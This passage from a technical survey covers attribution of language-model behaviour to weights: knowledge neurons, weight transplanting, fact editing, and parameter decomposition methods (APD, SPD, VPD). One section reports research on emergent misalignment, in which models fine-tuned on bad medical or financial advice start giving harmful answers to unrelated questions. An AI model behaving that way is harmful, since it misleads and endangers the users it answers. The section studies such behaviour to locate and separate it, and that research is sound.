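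For four relations involving personal information, such as place of birth and occupation, they also set to zero the outgoing weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the relation's facts. A neuron's outgoing weights form a vector that it adds to the residual stream when it is active, so this edit silences the neuron on every input. Perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the right answers, rose by between 37 and 141 per cent for the erased relation and by between 1 and 10 per cent for the others. This is the most convincing of their tests because it changes weights and measures the side effects.

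"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also tests whether editing weights can replace a fact with a false one. The edit subtracted the vector for the old answer from the outgoing weights of about four of the fact's neurons and added eight times the vector for the new answer. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34 per cent of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never succeeded. But a neuron's outgoing weights have no effect when its activation is zero, and many random neurons will have activations near zero on a given prompt. Neurons with high activations on the prompt would have been a better control.

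### What did the knowledge neurons contain?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar and found that it located grammatical number as readily as facts. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, one neuron had a high average score for both singular determiners, "this" and "that", and another did for the plurals, "these" and "those".

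That isn't a fault in the scores, because a gradient attribution finds neurons that affect the chosen behaviour measure, and the probability of "those" is as valid a measure as the probability of "Dublin". But it is a good reason to doubt that the neurons hold knowledge in any special sense. Niu and colleagues suggest that MLP weights store patterns of which tokens to produce, and they found that the method also picks up superficial cues such as how often words occur together.

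They also found that setting the selected neurons to zero shifted the model's probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word it preferred. An average fall of 29 per cent in probability can look large and still rarely change the answer, so a test should report both the change in probability and how often the answer changes.

Niu and colleagues also propose stricter tests for edited facts. A model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The editing method ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP, failed this test and another that replaced words with synonyms. These results suggest that an edit can change the response to one kind of prompt without changing all the responses that depend on the fact.

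Researchers have also tried to locate text that a model has memorised word for word. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks for this that Chang and colleagues published in 2024. The INJ benchmark checks each method's answer against the known location of the memorised information. The DEL benchmark tests the methods under more realistic conditions, by deleting the neurons they identify. The methods could find neurons that contribute to a memorised passage, but removing those neurons often damaged the model's memory of other passages too. A method can therefore correctly identify neurons that matter for one passage even when no set of neurons is specific to that passage.

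### Transplanting fine-tuned weights

The deletion tests don't show whether a small set of weights could produce a behaviour by itself. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues studied this in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, then copied some of the fine-tuned weights into the original model and left its other weights unchanged.

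The weights were chosen by mask learning, which gave each weight a graded switch between its original and fine-tuned values. At the start, only the weights that fine-tuning had changed most were switched on. The switches were then adjusted by 100 steps of gradient descent on the task's loss. Each step used gradient times difference, but computed it at a model that already had some of the weights transplanted.

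In the larger training setting, models with at most 0.01 per cent of their weights transplanted (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. Their average accuracy was 91.3 per cent on single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0 for full fine-tuning, and 80.9 per cent on tasks comparing two sentences, compared with 84.3. When the same small number of weights was chosen by how much they had changed, the results were much worse than with the learned selection, and random weights did no better.

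Depending on the task, the transplanted model gave the same answer as the fine-tuned model on 86 to 97 per cent of test examples, and its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than the fine-tuned model's was. The 99.99 per cent of weight changes that were not transplanted therefore contributed little to accuracy but made the fine-tuned model overconfident.

The result also depended heavily on the baseline. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the unselected weights to zero instead of their original values, even keeping 90 per cent of the weights preserved none of the skill. The small sets of weights hold what fine-tuning added, and they work only with the abilities RoBERTa already had.

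In models fine-tuned on several tasks together, the weights selected for different tasks overlapped little, though similar tasks shared more. Transplanting the weights for some tasks gave good performance on those and related tasks but not on the rest. Unlike accuracy on a single task, these results are evidence that the weights are specific to a task.

However, whether such a small set of weights exists may depend on how the model was trained as much as on the behaviour. Most of the experiments used stochastic gradient descent. After fine-tuning with AdamW, no small set transplanted well on the two tasks that Panigrahi and colleagues tried. Adding a small penalty on the total movement of the weights restored the effect. Plausibly, AdamW spreads the change across the network because it rescales the gradients, which makes the steps for different weights more equal.

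These experiments found the weights with a learned mask, so they don't show that a single gradient or integrated gradients would have ranked the same weights highly. The selection also began with the weights that had changed most, and many of those stayed in the final set. The experiments do show that very small sufficient sets of weights can exist, which sets a standard for gradient rankings.

### Can an edit succeed in the wrong place?

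In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the intuitive assumption that the place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, the model might answer "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Copying the clean output of a few MLP layers at one token into the noisy run may recover some of the lost probability. The tracing effect is the fraction recovered, so it is 0.5 if the probability rises halfway, to 0.462. Hase and colleagues copied five neighbouring layers at a time and took the highest effect over all tokens.

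They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best at layers with a high tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

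Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict. Most of the variation that the choice of layer explained must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

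They also tried versions of the editing problem closer to causal tracing. In one, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer to the noisy prompt. Tracing effects were related to success here, but ignoring them and always editing an early or middle layer still worked better.

The experiment shows that a successful edit doesn't confirm where a fact was stored. If we add a bias b = 0 to the output of the two-weight network, it computes v · ReLU(w · x) + b and still gives 6 at x = 1. Setting b to 3 then changes the output to exactly 9, although b contributed nothing to the original 6. Similarly, an edit can override a fact by changing weights that played no part in storing it. This also weakens one of Dai and colleagues' tests, since writing a new answer into a few neurons doesn't show that those neurons held the old one. Their suppression and erasure tests are better evidence.

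The experiment by Hase and colleagues shows that we can't assume the layer that carries a fact is the best one to edit. It doesn't show that localisation is impossible, or that attributions fail to predict the effect of deleting weights. Causal tracing scores activations in groups of layers, whereas a parameter attribution scores weights, and their main experiment inserted facts instead of removing the weights behind them. They regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study how models process facts.

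Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Fine-tuning only a model's biases can teach it a task well, but after ordinary fine-tuning, transplanting only the biases doesn't transfer the skill. So a network can learn a task in more places than a particular training run uses.

### Changes between two checkpoints

Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka attribution, which learns a ranking by trying to preserve a behaviour at many subset sizes, also works on the weight changes between two checkpoints. It gives one score to each row of a weight matrix, such as the weights that carry the residual stream into one MLP neuron. A graded switch moves each row between its baseline and trained values, and the user chooses the loss that trains the scores. As with activations, the first training step is closely related to integrated gradients, here along the straight line between the checkpoints.

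In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely. For example, a model trained to give misleading medical advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Arora and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the same weight changes cause both the narrow and the broad effects.

They fine-tuned several language models on bad medical or financial advice, and also on harmless tasks that are easier to measure. In one task, the model learned to answer French questions in German, and they tested whether it then answered English questions in German too. In others, it learned to use British spelling, write like a pirate or answer in capital letters. Each task had 7,200 training examples. The attribution used the same loss as the fine-tuning, so the highest scores went to the weight changes that contributed most to learning the narrow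 task.

Applying only 0.1 per cent of the weight changes recovered nearly all of the improvement in loss on new examples of the task. It recovered less of the improvement on the training examples, which suggests the remaining changes were partly memorisation. Less than 1 per cent of the changes was enough to reproduce the narrow behaviour. The broad behaviour usually needed more. On some tasks, a very small set of changes, often below 0.1 per cent, kept the narrow behaviour while almost eliminating the broad one.

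This separation wasn't reliable. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the narrow and broad effects appeared together on both the medical and spelling tasks as more of the changes were added. They were also hard to separate in Gemma 2 9B on the capital-letters task.

The ranking came from the loss on the narrow task, so a weight change that mattered only for the broad effect would not tend to rank highly. The results therefore don't show that broad effects are inherently more spread out across the weights. Using the broad behaviour as the measure B might reveal an equally small set of changes behind it. As in the transplanting experiments, the learned ranking shows that a small sufficient set exists, but not whether a gradient attribution would find it. In a separate experiment on refusals, using the expected-gradients ranking reduced the model's unrelated abilities more than using the learned one, which is one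 reason to doubt that it would.

### On which inputs does a single weight matter?

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) cites recent evidence from Orgad and colleagues that harmful generation in language models depends on a compact, removable set of weights. Like the other experiments in this area, that study starts with a behaviour and looks for its weights, whereas Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim choose a weight and look for the inputs on which it matters.

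*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) mainly studies transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero. According to the paper, these models perform simple tasks with circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models with comparable loss. Deleting the few components in a circuit severely impairs the task, even with the rest of the network intact. Because fewer weights are involved in each task, each one is more likely to have a recognisable role.

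Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set each weight in their sample to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's prediction changed at every position in a text. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote about 100 short programs, each intended to identify the positions where the weight matters. One program picked out the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

To test a program, they deleted the weight everywhere except at the positions that it picked out. Let C₀ be the intact model's average loss, C_del the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, C_in the loss with the weight kept only at the chosen positions, and C_out the loss with it kept only at the others. Then

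recovery = (C_del − C_in) / (C_del − C₀),

inverse = (C_del − C_out) / (C_del − C₀),

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

A perfect description has a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0 per cent, which were the values for the weight linked to "import" and "from". A description that covered every position would also get a perfect score, so they accepted only descriptions that applied to at most half of the positions. They counted a weight as interpretable if its best description scored at least 0.75.

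With so many candidate descriptions, some will fit the original text by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the best one on new text, and then on ten further samples. The last column counts only weights whose average score on those samples was reliably high:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
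| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so they give the most direct comparison. On the strictest test, the share of interpretable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The four models ranked in the same order at different thresholds and whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the choice of language model changed the percentages by up to about 30 points.

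In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose deletion raised the loss by at least 0.0001 were reliably interpretable. Very few weights in the dense models had such a large effect. The low figures for dense models are therefore harder to interpret, because tiny effects are difficult to measure and a weight could fail the test through noise. In Pythia, only 47 per cent of the variation in scores between weights was stable across text samples, compared with 85 to 90 per cent in the sparse models.

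Weight-level analysis can reveal distinctions that an attribution to a whole neuron would miss. For example, the activations of one neuron in the code model suggest that it simply detects numbers, but the descriptions of its nine nonzero incoming weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does. They are simple rules about nearby tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person", and a weight that mattered under that condition would count as uninterpretable. Even the most influential weights in the study changed the average loss by only around 0.001, so knowing where a weight matters isn't enough to control a behaviour with it.

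## Can attribution be given to directions in weight space instead of single weights?

The weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied each had a tiny effect, as we would expect if a model's abilities depend on many weights acting together. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once and doesn't reserve any weight for one task. A model could store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons across several layers, and the same neurons could help store other facts. One response is to train weight-sparse transformers, in which each weight contributes to fewer tasks. Another is to leave the model as it is and attribute its outputs to combinations of weights.

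Two weights are enough to show the idea. Let f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with θ* = (3, 1), and suppose that only two kinds of input ever occur, multiples of (1, 1) and multiples of (1, −1). The weight vector can be split into two parts, (3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1). The table gives the contribution of each weight and of each part:

| | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 2 |
| First weight | 3 | 3 |
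| Second weight | 1 | −1 |
| Part P₁ = (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Part P₂ = (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

Each part affects the output on only one input, although both weights affect it on both. Subtracting P₁ leaves the weights (1, −1), which give 0 on the first input and still give 2 on the second. The second weight is 1 because P₁ contributes 2 and P₂ contributes −1, so turning that weight on or off could not separate the effects of the two parts.

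P₁ and P₂ are parameter components, vectors with one entry for every parameter in the model. A full set of components P₁, …, P_C adds up to θ*. A component can have nonzero entries in every layer or in only one.

### Scoring a component with the Jacobian

*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Dan Braun and colleagues, introduced a way to find such components called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It scores component c on input x by

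A_c(x) = √( (1/d) · Σ_k ( Σ_i J_ki(x) · P_c,i )² ),

where J is the Jacobian of the model's d outputs. The inner sum projects row k of the Jacobian onto the component, which gives a first-order estimate of how much output k would fall if someone subtracted the component from the weights. The root mean square then combines the d estimates into one number without a sign. In the example there is one output and J is simply x, so P₁ scores |1·2 + 1·2| = 4 on the first input and |1·2 − 1·2| = 0 on the second.

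If each component contained a single weight, its score for one output would be the absolute value of gradient times weight. The score therefore has the same weaknesses as gradient times weight, including double counting across layers. For example, a component that contains both weights of the network v · ReLU(w · x) scores 12 at x = 1, although subtracting it changes the output by only 6. APD ranks components by these scores, so a mechanism that occupies two layers could outrank an equally important one in a single layer.

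### Three aims in training

There are infinitely many ways to split a vector into a sum, and (3, 0) + (0, 1) would be just as valid arithmetically as the split above. APD starts with random components and trains them towards three aims:

- **Faithfulness:** the components should add up to θ*. The penalty is the mean squared difference between their sum and the trained weights.
- **Minimality:** each input should need few components. The program scores all the components, adds up only the k with the highest scores, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output.
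- **Simplicity:** each component should do little. The penalty approximates the rank of its weight matrices. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices.

Braun and colleagues derive the last two aims from the principle that the best description is the shortest one. We describe what the network does on an input by listing the active components. Each component takes log₂C bits to identify, plus α bits for each unit of its rank. Suppose that C = 1,024 and α = 8. Two rank-one components that are always active together take 2·10 + 2·8 = 36 bits, while one component of rank two takes 10 + 2·8 = 26 bits, so merging them shortens the description. If they were active on different inputs, keeping them separate would take 18 bits on each of those inputs instead of 26. α therefore controls how finely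 the method divides the network. With α = 0, the shortest description is a single component equal to θ*.

A set of small expert networks, each good at one task and unrelated to the original network, can still meet these aims if one last component is added, equal to θ* minus all the others. The components then sum exactly to θ*, and any input needs only one expert. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that the output also stay the same when any combination of the inactive components is subtracted, fully or partly. The expert networks don't meet this requirement because subtracting half of them would leave a meaningless mixture. APD can't check every combination, so it relies on the gradient scores to estimate which components are inactive.

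### Toy networks with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was a toy model of superposition that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, and only the columns of active features should matter, so the right components are the five columns. APD found five components pointing almost exactly along these columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two. But APD's components were about 11 per cent too short, and training was so sensitive to its settings that this case needed a change to how the scores were computed.

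In the hardest of the main tests, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions, y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i), one for each input. About one input was active at a time. APD started with 130 components because some always stop being used during training. It learned one component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues checked these by removing half of the components at random. The output changed little if the component for the active input remained, but the error was much larger if that component was removed. Some components also computed part of a second function, which made the results less clear-cut.

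A version with the 50 neurons split between two layers gave similar results. The components spanned both layers, as they should, although more of them mixed two functions.

The 50 neurons compute the 100 functions only approximately. For an input of 1, the network should output 2 but gave about 1.6. A connection that bypasses the neurons supplies about 1 of that, so the neurons supply roughly 0.6 when they should supply 1. Bhagat and colleagues, who include one of APD's developers, argued in the title of a 2025 post that compressed computation is "(probably) not computation in superposition". Braun and colleagues had left that question open. If Bhagat and colleagues are right, success on this network is weaker evidence that APD can separate superposed computations.

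The known answer also turned out to be doubtful. APD split both of the network's weight matrices, the one into the neurons and the one out of them, into 100 parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that a later method found 100 parts in the first matrix but treated the second as a single rank-50 unit active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues believe APD split the second matrix incorrectly because k was poorly chosen. They had been unsure what the right answer was, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as the later method's closer match to the original network's connections.

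Choosing k is generally awkward because it requires knowing in advance how many mechanisms an input uses. Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28 per input on average, which spread some functions over several components. When they set it to 1, more components combined two whole functions.

### From gradients to random ablations

Braun and colleagues suspected that APD was fragile partly because of its gradient scores, since first-order estimates become unreliable when, for example, a softmax saturates. They suggested trying integrated gradients or learning a mask over the components for each input.

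Errors in the scores are more harmful in APD than in ordinary attribution. If APD wrongly gives a component a high score, it trains that component to reproduce the output, so systematic errors in the scores carry over to the components. This problem and the failed sanity checks led Bushnaq and colleagues to replace APD's scores in Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD).

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which take much less memory than full parameter vectors. For each subcomponent, a small neural network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 from the current activations. The training procedure then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number

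m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,

and penalises any change in the model's output. If g = 1, the subcomponent always stays intact. If g = 0.2, it can lose up to 80 per cent of its strength. A further penalty pushes every g towards 0, so g stays high only where removing the subcomponent would harm the output.

Ablating subcomponents by random amounts helps detect parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss the importance of both. With independent random strengths, the two usually don't cancel, and the average squared error is 1.5. Training can then lower the error by raising their importance.

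Parts that can replace each other are a harder case. If two subcomponents contribute a = 1 and b = 1 to min(1, a + b), removing either one alone changes nothing. For the output to stay the same under every permitted ablation, the two importances must add up to at least 1, but this doesn't determine how to divide the 1 between them. The split depends on the penalty, a sum of g^p over the importances g, which favours giving everything to one subcomponent if p is below 1 and an equal split if p is above 1. Learned importance avoids the errors of a gradient, but it still needs a convention for dividing credit between substitutes.

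SPD did better than APD on the toy networks. In the superposition model with five features, SPD's components had nearly the right length (a ratio of 0.993, compared with 0.893 for APD). SPD also handled two networks on which APD struggled or failed, including one that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons in three layers. However, its results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

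We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from abandoning gradients. SPD also removed the choice of k and the simplicity penalty, which had been shrinking the components, and it let every subcomponent learn from every input. Bushnaq and colleagues list all of these as likely reasons. They expect learned importance to be more accurate than even integrated gradients, but a direct test would change only the scores.

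### Adversarial ablations in a language model

Random ablations can miss rare but damaging combinations. Suppose 100 subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and another 100 each subtract 0.1. With random strengths, the errors mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.4. Keeping all the positive subcomponents and removing all the negative ones would move it by 10.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) therefore added adversarial ablations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to find the ablation strengths, within the limits set by each g, that change the model's output the most. It then trains the subcomponents and their importances so that the output changes little under both these ablations and random ones. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because otherwise a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated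 computations.

They applied VPD to their four-layer language model. They decomposed 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Most of the rest are in the token embeddings, which they did not decompose. The model used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each token. Each subcomponent contains at most 3,840 numbers, so 205 of them contain fewer than 800,000, which is less than 3 per cent of the number of weights in the decomposed matrices.

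How well those subcomponents reproduce the model depends on what happens to the others. The last column of the table shows how much of the original training it would take to reach the same loss:

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, intact | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |
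| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 cancels the benefit of 88 per cent of the training, even though it is numerically small. The 205 subcomponents therefore reproduce most of what the model learned early in training and much less of what it learned later.

Stronger adversarial ablations cause more serious failures. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablation strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160, at which point the output had little to do with the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to such a search, but they argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. That's plausible, because superposition makes inactive parts interfere slightly, and an adversarial search can combine thousands of these individually harmless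 effects in ways that would never occur on real text.

The subcomponents are often easy to describe. One in the second layer is important on the word "it", and another on words such as "and" and "but". Many also span several attention heads. One pair, active on nearly every token, makes several heads in that layer attend to recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. Attribution to single heads would have divided this behaviour among them without showing that they share it.

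### Comparison with transcoders and a hand edit

The main alternative is a transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using many units, few of which are active at a time. Some transcoders imitate a single layer, and cross-layer transcoders help imitate several. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with each kind of transcoder. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whether the researchers counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or total parameters in use.

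This comparison favoured VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer did better on every measure, but they still found it less prone to overfitting its training objective. In a test where a language model had to spot the odd one out among texts that activate the same part, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder units, provided that importances below 0.1 were counted as zero.

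VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders was that the number of subcomponents it used stayed stable when more were available. Transcoders used nearly all the units they were given, dividing broad features into narrower ones as the number of units grew. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half, one, two or four times the standard number available. An invented subcomponent has to be harmless when it's switched back on in arbitrary combinations, which discourages splitting one mechanism into many. The number of subcomponents VPD uses therefore depends more on the model than the number of transcoder units does, although the training penalties still influence it.

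Parameter components are also useful in practice because anyone who has identified one can change it directly in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues used their subcomponents to rewrite by hand the part of the language model involved in predicting emoticons. They present the edit as a proof of concept that understanding the parameters can lead to predictable changes. But given what Hase and colleagues found about editing, a successful edit isn't strong evidence that the decomposition is correct.

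### Where gradients remain

Knowing which subcomponents matter on an input doesn't tell us how they work together. To trace this, Bushnaq and colleagues returned to gradients. Let a_c be the activation of subcomponent c, meaning how strongly the layer's input points in the direction that the subcomponent reads from. The attribution from an earlier subcomponent s to a later one t is

attr(s → t) = (∂a_t/∂a_s)* · a_s · g_s.

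This score is gradient times activation, multiplied by the importance of the earlier subcomponent. The asterisk means the program blocks the gradient through all other subcomponents, so the score includes only the direct effect of s on t.

For the prompt "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, then linked them with these attributions. The strongest links formed two routes. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other responds to the verb by favouring a pronoun. The full model's top prediction changed to "his" when they removed one subcomponent on the first route.

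The number of subcomponents in the graph depended on the ablations used in the search. A search that simply removed the unimportant subcomponents kept six, which predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. They even worked on "The lady lost". But adversarially restoring some of the removed subcomponents reduced the probability to below 0.0005. A search with random ablations kept 14 subcomponents and failed the same test. A search that included adversarial ablations kept 150, and the test reduced the probability only to 0.443.

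The six subcomponents are enough to promote "her", but they don't include the parts that suppress other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, which usually tests a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way. Consistent with this, some circuits in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did. A small circuit is still useful for finding out what can produce a prediction, and adversarial ablations are an unusually harsh test, since no ordinary text creates them. But the small graph doesn't show that the rest of the model is irrelevant.

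Even the larger graph leaves much unexplained. Each link reduces a nonlinear interaction to one number that holds only near one input, and a saturated softmax can make that number unrepresentative. Bushnaq and colleagues say that explaining an attribution graph isn't the same as explaining the computation, and they didn't try to interpret all 150 subcomponents. They consider describing the nonlinear interactions an important next step. VPD no longer uses gradients to choose the parts, but it still uses them to link the parts, where the same errors can occur.

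### Decomposing the gradients themselves

In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed a gradient-based approach called local loss landscape decomposition. As Bushnaq and colleagues describe it, the method computes the gradient of a loss that compares the model's output with a baseline output. It then looks for low-rank parameter components so that combining a few of them in the right proportions can reconstruct the gradient for each input.

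The two-weight example at the start of this section shows why this can work. With a baseline output of 0 and the loss ½f(x)², the gradient is f(x) · x. This is (4, 4) for the input (1, 1) and (2, −2) for the input (1, −1), so the gradients point in the same directions as P₁ and P₂. The input (1, 0), which uses both parts, has the gradient (3, 0) = 1.5 · (1, 1) + 1.5 · (1, −1). Decomposing the gradients reveals this mixture, but grouping similar gradients would treat it as a third mechanism. The loss needs a separate baseline output because comparing the model's output with itself would give a gradient of zero.

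This uses gradients directly, which backpropagation computes in one pass per input. However, the decomposition cannot detect a mechanism on inputs where it is saturated. SPD and VPD run the model many more times during training, but they test large changes directly.

### Do mechanisms add up in weight space?

APD, SPD and VPD all assume that a network's mechanisms combine by addition. The mechanisms' weights must sum to θ*, and on any input, removing the unused mechanisms, wholly or partly, must not change the output. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity. It restricts how mechanisms can share weights but doesn't require the network to be linear.

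The restriction matters because weights in different layers multiply each other. In the network v · ReLU(w · x), suppose one mechanism has weights (v, w) = (2, 1) and another has (0, 2). At x = 1 they give 2 and 0 separately, but their sum, (2, 3), gives 6. The extra 4 is the v of the first mechanism times the w of the second. Removing either mechanism changes the output, so they don't count as separate mechanisms on this input. The assumption can hold in a deep network only if such cross terms are small or later nonlinearities remove them.

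Some evidence supports the assumption that mechanisms add together approximately linearly. Mathematical constructions that compute many functions in superposition add mechanisms with only a little noise, and the random removals in the toy networks changed the output only slightly. Braun and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in larger networks is an empirical question. VPD's results on the language model are compatible with it, but the loss of 2.84 under random ablation could mean either that mechanisms don't quite add linearly or that training hasn't found the right ones.

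The methods also assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and they treat layers as natural boundaries. APD's rank penalty can be higher for a computation that uses two layers than for the same computation in one. SPD and VPD confine each subcomponent to one matrix, so a mechanism that crosses layers appears as several subcomponents, which then need to be grouped. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a grouping procedure for VPD but rarely used it, because the separate subcomponents were usually interpretable.

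There is no known correct decomposition of a language model to check the components against. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says the method still needs to be tested on a network with known interference. Such a test could show whether the components separate what the network learned to do from the side effects of storing more features than it has dimensions. Ablations alone can't show this, because interference that affects the output is also causally important.
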